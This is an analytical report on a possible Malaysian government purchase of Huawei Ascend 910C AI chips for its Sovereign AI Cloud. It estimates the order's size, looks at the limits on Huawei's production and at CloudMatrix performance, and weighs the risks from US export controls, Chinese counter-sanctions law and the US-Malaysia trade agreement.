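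Malaysia could be the first foreign government to buy the chips from Huawei. No earlier sale is confirmed, although Zhipu's government customers leave real doubt and Brazil could take delivery first. This kind of first would help Huawei's later sales most, because other governments could ask Malaysian officials how long delivery took, how much software Telekom Malaysia had to adapt and whether Huawei kept up its support under American pressure. A buyer that had kept an earlier purchase secret could not serve as a reference customer in this way, so a Malaysian order would have nearly the same commercial value even if, as Bloomberg's qualifier "known" allows, there had been an earlier secret sale.

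Bloomberg's version of the claim holds if Malaysia signs, because Brazil decided to buy from both sides. However, Nvidia halted shipments to Malaysia in November 2026, so buying Huawei's chips while Nvidia's are unavailable would not clearly show that Malaysia preferred them. Buyers elsewhere with access to both would therefore learn less from its decision.

Huawei does not need to beat Nvidia outright to build an export business, although such a win would get the most attention in Washington. In South Korea, it is offering to be a second supplier, and Brazil has shown how a government can use Huawei this way while still buying American chips. More governments are likely to accept this arrangement than to give up Nvidia altogether.

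Malaysia's claim to the first national flagship project is weaker, since Brazil announced its plan first and has budgeted for it. Malaysia could still have the first one in operation. That would help Huawei more than being first to announce, because ministries would rely on the chips every day and other governments could see how well they worked. A minister announced a national deployment in May 2025, but no one has shown that Huawei sold any chips as a result.

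## How large the order would be and whether Huawei could repeat it

If Malaysia chose the 910C, it would probably buy between 3,700 and 11,900 chips, and Huawei would receive roughly $150 million to $300 million. Nobody has reported a quantity, so these are estimates that depend on several assumptions. Huawei probably makes that many 910Cs in less than two weeks. Repeating the sale would be harder, because the 910C depends on a stock of foreign memory that is running out.

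### From the budget to a number of chips

The estimate uses one formula:

chips = budget × share spent on computing hardware ÷ installed price per chip

The government has not said how much of the $494 million budget is for computing hardware. The low case assumes 30 per cent, with the rest paying for a building, power connections, storage, software and several years of staff. The high case assumes 60 per cent, which would be plausible if Telekom Malaysia put the machines in a data centre it already runs.

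The best starting point for the price is Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Its sources said a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, by September. A board carries the accelerator and its memory, but it also needs a server, ordinary processors, network switches, cables, a rack and cooling. The high case assumes these add about half the board's price, for an installed price of $25,000 per chip. The low case assumes $40,000, to allow for an export mark-up, spare parts and a support contract.

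| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $494 million | $494 million |
| Share spent on computing hardware | 30% | 60% |
| Spending on computing hardware | $148 million | $296 million |
| Installed price per chip | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Chips | about 3,700 | about 11,900 |
| Equivalent in 384-chip systems | about 10 | about 31 |

The Skyvast plan of 2025 offers a rough check. It budgeted $160 million for 3,000 chips, or about $53,000 per chip with everything included. At that rate, Malaysia's budget would buy about 9,300 chips, which is inside the range. Even if the government could spend the whole 2 billion ringgit on bare boards at the September price, it would get about 30,000.

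The hardware share is the weakest assumption, since raising it from 30 to 60 per cent doubles the order by itself. The price could also be lower than in either case if Huawei offered Malaysia the steep discounts that Semafor described. A 30 per cent discount on the boards in the high case would cost Huawei about $58 million, which a company of its size could treat as a marketing expense.

### The order beside Huawei's sales and output

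Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters in May. If Huawei supplied all the computing hardware for Malaysia's order and delivered it within a year, the order would be worth between 1.2 and 2.5 per cent of one year's AI chip revenue.

The order would be an even smaller share of output, at less than 1 per cent of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that the research group Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. Chinese customers buy far more. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is more than thirteen times the high case for Malaysia.

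Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because analysts count different things. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) added up the dies that Huawei had obtained or could make, then checked how many it had enough memory to finish. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, relied on people who knew the company's plans. Epoch AI modelled each source of memory separately and matched it to the chip that could use it.

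| Source | Year | Estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies in all |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 Ascend chips |
| Gulf News | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a four-die successor; up to 1.6 million dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using only Chinese-made HBM |
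| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs |

The 2025 figures for the 910C are inconsistent. Each 910C contains two dies, so 653,000 of them would need 1.3 million dies, more than Bloomberg's sources gave for the entire Ascend line. Patel and colleagues also rejected a much lower figure then circulating, 200,000 chips.

The forecasts for 2026 are easier to reconcile. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assumed that a serious AI chip needs HBM and that Huawei would soon have only Chinese-made HBM. Huawei then built the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total and probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory. Epoch AI also counts leftover and smuggled foreign HBM. Its estimate for Chinese-made HBM alone is about 240,000 chips, close to the SemiAnalysis forecast.

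Epoch AI's total also fits the revenue forecast. At the prices Reuters gives for January 2026, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, excluding any 950DT sales. The match is rough because Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud and has since raised its prices, but it makes an annual output of more than a million chips more plausible.

### What limits production

Huawei designs the chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes most of the dies. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

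Many of the dies that SMIC prints do not work. The share that do, called the yield, falls exponentially as dies get larger, because one defect can ruin a whole die. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the 950's dies for this reason. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's (roughly 665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 45 per cent of dies the size of the 950's (about 400 square millimetres). Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose process is more mature, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

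Huawei's AI dies also compete for factory space, because the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon and Huawei's own phone business use the same family of SMIC processes, as Tom's Hardware points out. But Patel and colleagues expected that SMIC's capacity would no longer be the main constraint by the end of 2025. They forecast that its advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers (the discs from which dies are cut) a month in 2026, and thought a third of this would be ample for Ascend.

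Patel and colleagues identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in Ascend production. A 910C needs eight stacks of it, and South Korean and American companies dominate the market. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks by September 2025, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, between Washington's announcement of new controls and the date they took effect. Chinese chipmakers have since turned to grey-market HBM at several times the price buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters.

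Chinese production has been slow to replace these imports. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM. Huawei says it designed the memory for the 950 line, but has not said who makes it. The 950DTs are the chips Chinese customers are most anxious to get, and Huawei will probably ship fewer of them than Epoch AI estimates unless its supplier is producing more HBM than outsiders can see.

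### How many such orders Huawei could fill

Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the orders behind the $12 billion forecast come from groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep pace with demand, as Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported from the company's annual conference. Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters found that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and Bloomberg reported a 60 per cent increase.

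Even so, Huawei could supply several governments with orders like Malaysia's. Six orders at the high estimate would total about 71,000 chips, less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's figure for 2026 and less than half of what DeepSeek wants for one site. Chinese customers would wait a little longer, though one order would barely affect them. Huawei would also miss out on rising prices at home if it sold chips abroad at a discount. It might accept that loss for political reasons, because it leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad.

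Huawei could not supply an order as large as those in the Gulf. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 6.75 times the peak speed of an Ascend 950, so matching on paper the 35,000 Nvidia processors that Washington approved for the Emirati company G42 would take about 236,000 Ascend 950s. That is nearly three quarters of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. For the near future, Huawei's plausible foreign customers are governments that want a few thousand chips, such as Malaysia's. Bloomberg's *Huawei mira contrato de IA no Egito* (2026) reports on Huawei's bid in Egypt, where planned data centres could provide another such sale.

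### The 910C beside newer chips

A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply but less exact. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops and Huawei's 950 reaches 2, according to Epoch AI. With 8-bit numbers, the 950 reaches 1 petaflop, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

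The older 910C is faster than the 950 at 8-bit work. Test results from Huawei engineers imply that it peaks at about 1.5 petaflops. But the 910C does 8-bit arithmetic with whole numbers, while the 950 can also use the more flexible 8-bit and 4-bit formats that newer models tend to use. The 910C also has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek was serving its models on in 2025.

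For a service that answers questions, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, often matters more than peak speed. The chip has to reread a large part of the model's parameters for every word the model writes. The next table combines Epoch AI's bandwidth figures with the September prices from Reuters, except for the B300's price, which is Epoch AI's rough figure.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Price of one card or chip | Bandwidth per $1,000 (gigabytes a second) |
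|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | $16,400 | 195 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | $11,900 | 134 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | $37,300 | 107 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8.0 | $40,000 | 200 |

Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, at which it would have matched the B300 on bandwidth per dollar. After the price increases, it no longer does. The 910C now offers the most bandwidth per dollar of Huawei's chips, roughly the same as the B300. This comparison covers only bandwidth and excludes the cost of servers and electricity. The figures are also based on Chinese customers' quotes, and Malaysia might pay a different price.

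### Linking 384 chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining many of them together. CloudMatrix 384, its best-known system, links 384 chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. This approach makes sense for large models, which have to be divided among many chips that constantly exchange results and sit idle much of the time if the links are slow.

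*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers, with eight Ascend chips each, and a total of 192 ordinary processors. The other four contain only network switches. Any chip can send data directly to any other. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a millionth of a second. Connecting the chips this way requires a great deal of extra hardware. According to the paper, each server has seven switch chips and the four network racks hold 112 more, so a complete system needs 448 switch chips for its 384 Ascend chips.

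The researchers, from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Part of the model's network is split into "experts", and each token goes to only a few of them. The team placed exactly one expert on each die, which would have been impractical with slow links. They also ran the two stages of inference on separate groups of chips. The model reads the user's prompt in the first stage, called prefill, and writes the answer one token at a time in the second, called decode.

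Each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second when reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When writing answers, each produced 1,943 tokens a second with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens in any one answer. Output fell to 538 tokens a second when that gap had to stay below 15 milliseconds. After the model was converted to 8-bit integers, its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was about the same as that of DeepSeek's official service.

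The paper's main claim is that the system processed more tokens per unit of peak computing speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. This measure favours systems with good links between chips, because it depends mostly on how well the software uses the chips and little on how fast they are. Each Huawei chip generated tokens at close to the average of 1,850 a second that DeepSeek reported for each of its H800s, but DeepSeek's figure came from a live service and Huawei's from a controlled test. Both Nvidia chips were also much slower than Nvidia's B300.

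Independent tests of the complete system are hard to find, so the best outside evidence is how Chinese developers use Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model because of problems training on Huawei hardware, and that it still ran most of its inference on Western chips. A year later, The Straits Times reported that laboratories such as DeepSeek still trained mainly on Nvidia chips but increasingly ran the finished models on Chinese ones. These choices show that experienced engineers are willing to run very large services on Ascend, but not that Ascend is better, because Chinese developers cannot freely buy Nvidia's best products.

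The system's main drawback is its electricity use. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has conceded that a single Ascend chip cannot match Nvidia's, and IEEE ComSoc names the power consumption of the huge linked systems as the other weakness. Epoch AI's totals imply that an Ascend 910C has about four fifths of the on-paper processing power of an Nvidia H100, while the average Nvidia chip shipped in 2026 has nearly four times that of an H100. Malaysia could therefore get the same on-paper processing power from about 2,400 of those Nvidia chips as from 11,900 910Cs. Each Nvidia chip would draw more power than a 910C, but Malaysia would have only a fifth as many chips to power, cool and connect.

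As a rough estimate, if each 910C draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the switches and cooling, Malaysia's installation would need between 5.6 and 18 megawatts. Running it all year at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $5 million to $16 million. At the upper end, five years of electricity would use up about 16 per cent of the project's budget. Malaysia can probably afford that, but it would offset part of any discount on the chips.

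### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Telekom Malaysia's current AI service runs on Nvidia chips, so its engineers would have to learn Huawei's software as well or move everything to it. Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the work to Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. CANN consists of a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that schedules the work, and libraries of common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers.

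Moving a common model to Ascend can be fairly simple. Engineers install an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN, point the program at the Ascend chips and check that its answers still match. A program with operations written specially for CUDA takes more work, because engineers have to find equivalents in Huawei's libraries or write new ones in Huawei's programming language. To run a model that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers on the 910C, the operator has to convert it and check that it has not lost accuracy. Engineers also have to adjust how the model is divided among the chips, which accounts for much of the speed in Huawei's paper.

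Zuo and colleagues, who are describing their employer's product, say that the adapters make moving existing work "almost friction-free". But Epoch AI, in an analysis of Chinese computing, calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA. Huawei's specialists wrote the software for the CloudMatrix test, and Telekom Malaysia would probably not get the same speed without their help. A sensible contract would put Huawei engineers on site for at least the first year and require them to train local staff.

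### Whether a government cloud needs the best chips

The Sovereign AI Cloud does not seem to need the fastest chips. Searching, translating or summarising government files with an open model (one whose parameters anyone may download) is almost entirely inference, and Chinese companies already use Ascend for inference.

In Huawei's tests, a chip produced 1,943 tokens a second with a gap of 50 milliseconds between each user's tokens. At that rate each user receives 20 tokens a second, faster than most people read, and one chip can write about 97 answers at once. If Malaysia bought 3,700 chips and used half of them for writing answers, the cloud could in theory write about 180,000 at once, or 45,000 if Telekom Malaysia achieved only a quarter of Huawei's speed. Most civil servants would be reading, typing or in meetings at any given moment, so even the lower figure looks like plenty for a chat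 service.

AI agents would change this calculation, since one agent can process and generate text for hours on a single task and a ministry might run thousands of them. Training would change it more. Adapting an open model to Malay or to government documents is feasible on a few hundred chips, but building a leading model from scratch would expose the weaknesses that have kept Chinese laboratories on Nvidia hardware. The 910C is good enough for private inference on open models, where price, electricity and support matter more than peak speed, but it is a poor choice if Malaysia's wish to be more than a consumer of foreign technology means training its own large models.

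### Why the 910C, and what a buyer would need after delivery

Bloomberg attributed the choice to limited production of the 950 line. That explanation fits the 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, better than the 950PR, which entered mass production in March and accounts for most of Huawei's orders this year, according to Arámburo. But the 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, and a buyer would normally pair it with another chip to generate the answers. The 910C can do both jobs reasonably well, costs less than half as much as the 950DT and has been in use in China for longer. Huawei may also find it easier to spare, now that its Chinese customers are ordering the newer chips.

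However, the 910C is near the end of its production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 of them in 2026 from its remaining Samsung memory and from HBM smuggled in during 2025, and assumes this memory will run out by the end of the year. The older Samsung stacks do not fit the 950DT, so Huawei has a reason to keep making 910Cs while the stacks last. To make more after that, Huawei would have to find more foreign memory or use scarce Chinese HBM in an outdated chip.

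Malaysia would therefore be wise to buy spare parts with the original order. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the chips failed each year, the cloud would need about 110 to 360 replacements a year, or up to 1,800 over five years. It would also need spare switches and ordinary processors. Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made some of these parts for Huawei through shell companies, so they may be no easier to replace than the chips. Telekom Malaysia would also depend on Huawei for CANN updates, security fixes and support for new open models, and would need a written promise that Huawei will continue to provide these for the 910C after it moves on to later products.

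Those products are arriving quickly. Huawei originally planned to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Peddie reported that Huawei split the 960 into two chips at its September 2026 conference and brought the training version forward by three quarters, which would put that version's release in early 2027. The 970 is due in 2028. If Malaysia signed in early 2027, its cloud could open with chips two generations old.

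A second foreign government could probably not buy the same installation. By the time Malaysian officials had a year's experience to share, Huawei would be selling the 950DT or the 960, which have different memory, different number formats and much higher prices. Malaysia's experience with CANN, delivery times and Huawei's engineers would still help the second buyer, more than its experience with the chip itself. Huawei would also have to fill the order from the scarce supply of HBM that DeepSeek and ByteDance are competing for.

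## Whether US export rules could deter or punish a buyer

Huawei can probably supply the chips, but American law could make them risky to buy. BIS has warned since May 2025 that anyone who buys or uses a 910C may be breaking US export rules, even if neither the chip nor the buyer enters the United States. As of early December 2026, no penalty for using Ascend chips outside China was publicly known. An export case against the Malaysian government is unlikely. The United States could more easily pressure the companies that would build the cloud, or respond with tariffs and slower licences for Nvidia chips.

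### How American law follows a Chinese chip

The US claim to authority over a Huawei chip sale to Malaysia depends on how Huawei's suppliers made the chip. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made product is subject to US export controls if its makers used certain American software or technology, or machines derived from them. Chip factories, including those in China, depend heavily on such machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has extended the rules over time, for instance in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

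An item subject to US controls may need a licence when it moves from one company to another. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the makers of a Chinese AI chip probably needed a licence when the designer sent its design files to a factory, when the factory delivered the finished chip, and when a company on the Entity List took part in the transaction.

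The Entity List names companies that BIS considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers generally need a licence to send these companies goods subject to US controls. The United States added Huawei in 2019, and a mark on Huawei's entry extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods. The listing limits what Huawei can buy but does not forbid others from buying its products, which helps explain how Telekom Malaysia can run its cloud network on Huawei equipment.

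General Prohibition 10 extends the law to the buyer by forbidding anyone to deal in an item subject to US controls while knowing that an export violation has occurred, or will occur, in connection with it. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS has published its presumption that Huawei and its suppliers lacked the necessary licences, so a company that buys a 910C after that warning can hardly claim that it did not know.

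The presumption is the weakest step in this argument because BIS relies on probability, not evidence about particular chips. For the 910C, however, the probability looks high. TSMC reportedly made many of the chip's dies, and it would have needed US permission to make them for Huawei. A buyer could rebut the presumption by showing that BIS had authorised production, but Huawei almost certainly has no such authorisation.

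BIS has used General Prohibition 10 this way before. Until 2022, according to Lichtenbaum, it mostly applied the rule to companies that had reported their own violations. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list, which grew to hundreds of aircraft, of planes that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of US controls. Any company that serviced a listed plane could no longer claim not to know about the apparent violation. Each entry was about a specific plane and its flights, which is a firmer basis than a presumption about a whole class of chips.

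### What the May 2025 guidance covers

BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025 names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The same presumption applies to any AI chip above a certain performance level from a company headquartered in China. General Prohibition 10 can also cover boards and servers. The newer 950 line is not listed but is probably fast enough to be covered, so Malaysia would gain little legal protection by waiting for it.

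The forbidden acts include buying, ordering, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing a chip. Lichtenbaum points to a related regulation that also prohibits negotiations to facilitate such dealings, so a buyer could in principle break the rules before signing anything.

According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have taken an even broader view in talks with industry groups. They said a company could be liable for supplying any part that someone else would build into a server containing one of these chips, and that a software update could count as servicing the chip if the software supports its use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because the supplier arguably does nothing to the Huawei chip itself. He suggests that BIS explain its reasoning in an official document.

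The guidance's one exception is that BIS will not act against someone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by destructive testing. A Malaysian laboratory could take a 910C apart, but a trial service for one ministry would probably not qualify. For any other purpose, a buyer needs authorisation from BIS, which also tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the chip's makers were authorised.

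In its first announcement, which was blunter than the guidance, BIS said that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). BIS removed those words within days. In the revised version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it referred only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips.

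The edit changed the announcement's tone more than the law. BIS kept the guidance, which still warns companies in the United States and abroad, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reads its scope the same way in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. But a warning about risk leaves BIS freer to ignore a purchase than a statement that every use is illegal would. The revised announcement was still on the agency's website in September 2026, and BIS had not announced a withdrawal of the guidance by early December.

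### China's counter-threat

China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May 2025 by calling the guidance "unilateral bullying" and a breach of international law. It warned that anyone who helped carry it out might violate Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* translates the ministry as saying that the US measures "may constitute" discriminatory restrictions, which did not commit China to act.

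A year later China had begun to use such powers. In May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order forbidding people and companies in China to comply with a foreign measure. The order, described in Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), concerned US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. Later that month the justice ministry blocked cooperation with a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Neither action concerned Ascend chips.

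The rules behind the refinery order would fit a dispute over Malaysia's cloud well. They focus on foreign laws that stop a Chinese company from trading normally with a third country, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). But an order under them would bind people and companies in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. A bank with a branch in Shanghai could not ignore such an order, but Telekom Malaysia largely could unless it had a business in China.

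Private lawsuits are another risk. In early 2026 the Chinese company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million, the value of transfers the banks had stopped because of US sanctions. According to Morrison Foerster, two Chinese courts accepted the cases, and both were still pending.

These laws make cancelling a Huawei order riskier than never placing one. If Malaysia chose Nvidia in an open tender, China would struggle to show that Malaysia had enforced an American restriction. But Huawei could seek damages in a Chinese court if Telekom Malaysia signed with it and then withdrew, citing the guidance. American pressure is therefore likely to work best before a buyer signs a contract.

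### Who could face a penalty

The guidance mentions imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, but gives no amounts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum criminal penalty for each violation at a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. It set the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $300,000, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If Huawei received $150 million to $300 million for Malaysia's chips, the civil maximum would be about $300 million to $600 million, the upper end of which is more than the cloud's whole budget.

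Telekom Malaysia is the most obvious target, because it would probably order, install and run the chips. It could refuse to pay an American fine, at least for a while. Losing export privileges would be harder to withstand, since other companies could no longer send it goods or software subject to US controls. It would still need spare parts and updates for its existing Nvidia hardware, whatever it bought from Huawei.

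Contractors would gain less from the project than the buyer and may risk just as much. A logistics company could be liable for moving the servers, and an engineering firm for maintaining them. An American software company could be liable for providing an update, on the broad reading that BIS officials gave to industry. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, by the law firm Freshfields, warns of both direct and indirect involvement. Some suppliers would probably stay away without waiting for a court to decide whether BIS was right, and Huawei would have to replace them with its own staff or other Chinese firms.

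Banks are in a similar position. The government is paying for the cloud from its budget and may not need a loan, but a bank would still have to transfer the money to Huawei. A bank that relies on American branches or dollar payments could lose far more than its fee. Lenders were already nervous for other reasons. In November 2026, Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that they were reassessing the risks of Malaysian data centres after the new US restrictions. Huawei could ask a Chinese bank to handle the payment, but that would not protect Telekom Malaysia.

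Malaysian officials face a smaller risk. The guidance addresses "all persons and companies", so an official who approved or negotiated the order could in theory fall under the prohibition. But prosecuting an official of a friendly government for a public purchase of a few thousand chips would cause a disproportionate diplomatic crisis.

Lichtenbaum wrote for companies and did not discuss what BIS could do to a foreign government. Prison terms cannot apply to a ministry, and BIS would struggle to collect a fine from one that refused to pay. It could restrict exports to the agency that owned the cloud, or pursue the companies working with the government instead.

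No penalties are known, but that is weak evidence that BIS would do nothing. BIS has had few targets outside China, since the only installation there with a reported number of chips is Skyvast's eight-chip server in Malaysia. BIS may have thought the server too small to pursue, or been unable to trace the seller. A government order for several thousand 910Cs would be a much clearer test.

### The trade agreement with the United States

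Malaysia has also made promises about export controls in a trade agreement. Donald Trump and Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, sixteen days after Anwar announced the cloud. Several of its clauses bear on a Huawei order:

| Article | Commitment | Bearing on a Huawei order |
|---|---|---|
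| 5.2(1) | Malaysia aligns with US export controls and ensures that its companies do not undermine them | General Prohibition 10 is part of those controls |
| 5.2(2) | Malaysia cooperates, consistent with its own law, toward restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List | Huawei is on the list |
| 5.2(4) | The United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers export controls | Could affect licences for Nvidia chips |
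| 5.3(3) | The United States may end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signs a new trade pact that endangers essential US interests | An order for chips is not a trade pact |
| 5.3(4) | Malaysia does not buy nuclear reactors or fuel from certain countries unless it has no comparable alternative | Covers nuclear purchases only |
| 6.2 | State-owned or state-controlled companies buy on commercial grounds and do not discriminate against US goods | Probably applies to Telekom Malaysia |

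The first clause helps the United States most. In it, Malaysia promises to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and American officials could argue that a government cannot do this while buying a chip that BIS has named. Malaysia could reply that BIS guidance only interprets a rule, and that the clause applies "through its domestic regulatory process". It could also point out that the nuclear clause explicitly restricts purchases of reactors and fuel, while the main text has no such restriction for AI chips.

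Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) reads the agreement narrowly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law. It cites the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which it describes as governing exports, transit and transfers of sensitive technology. A government buying chips for its own use is importing them, so that law may give Malaysia no reason to stop buying. The ministry's reading is less convincing when compared with the agreement's text, because it leaves out both the promise to align with US controls and the clause on the Entity List.

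Article 6.2 may also explain why a source told Bloomberg that the government regards its decision as purely commercial. If Telekom Malaysia compared bids and chose Huawei on price and delivery, it could say that it had followed the agreement. A second tender open to American suppliers would greatly strengthen that defence, while a direct award to Huawei would weaken it.

The agreement does not appear to be in force. It takes effect 60 days after both governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In June 2026, five opposition members of parliament were challenging it in court, and Anwar and the government applied to have the case struck out (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026). In July, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult parliament before any decision on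 ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). No ratification was known as of early December.

Both governments nevertheless use the agreement in their argument over tariffs. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods over alleged excess production. Johari told parliament that this could bring the total to 28 per cent, including an existing 10 per cent tariff over forced labour, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). He objected that the United States had promised a ceiling of 19 per cent.

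According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026), the Trade Representative was also considering tariffs of up to 25 per cent if the talks or Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027. The stated grounds do not involve Huawei, but the timing is awkward for a Malaysian order of its chips. Johari would find it hard to hold the United States to its tariff promise while his government disregarded its own promise on export controls.

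A tariff increase may worry Malaysia more than a fine because of the sums involved. Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth 198.65 billion ringgit in 2024, according to MITI. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of these exports would cost about 2 billion ringgit a year, as much as the entire Sovereign AI Cloud. The real figure would be lower, because some goods are exempt and American importers would absorb part of the cost. Even so, a small tariff increase could cancel out any discount that Huawei offered.

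The agreement would give Malaysia little protection even if it were in force. Article 7.4 allows either side to impose extra tariffs to protect its economic or national security. It also allows a government that alleges a breach to act under its own law, and calls for consultations first only "when practicable".

### Whether the threat is enough

The threat of punishment has had some success. Malaysian officials backed away from the Skyvast project a week after BIS issued the guidance, although the political reaction in Washington may have mattered more than the guidance itself. *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia urged its data centre operators to cut ties with seven companies that the United States had just put on the Entity List. Many of those operators depend on American chips, so they had a strong reason to comply.

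Huawei's own position in Malaysia suggests that US rules do not always deter buyers. It has been on the Entity List for seven years, yet it still supplies Telekom Malaysia and has an agreement with the national cybersecurity agency. By September the government was evaluating the 910C, sixteen months after BIS had named that chip in its guidance. The guidance may still keep Huawei from getting the order.

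An unpunished purchase would badly weaken the guidance. BIS claims authority over every advanced AI chip from China. If a government openly ran thousands of them without consequences, other potential buyers would see that states, at least, could ignore that claim. American officials would therefore have a reason to respond even if they cared little about Malaysia's cloud.

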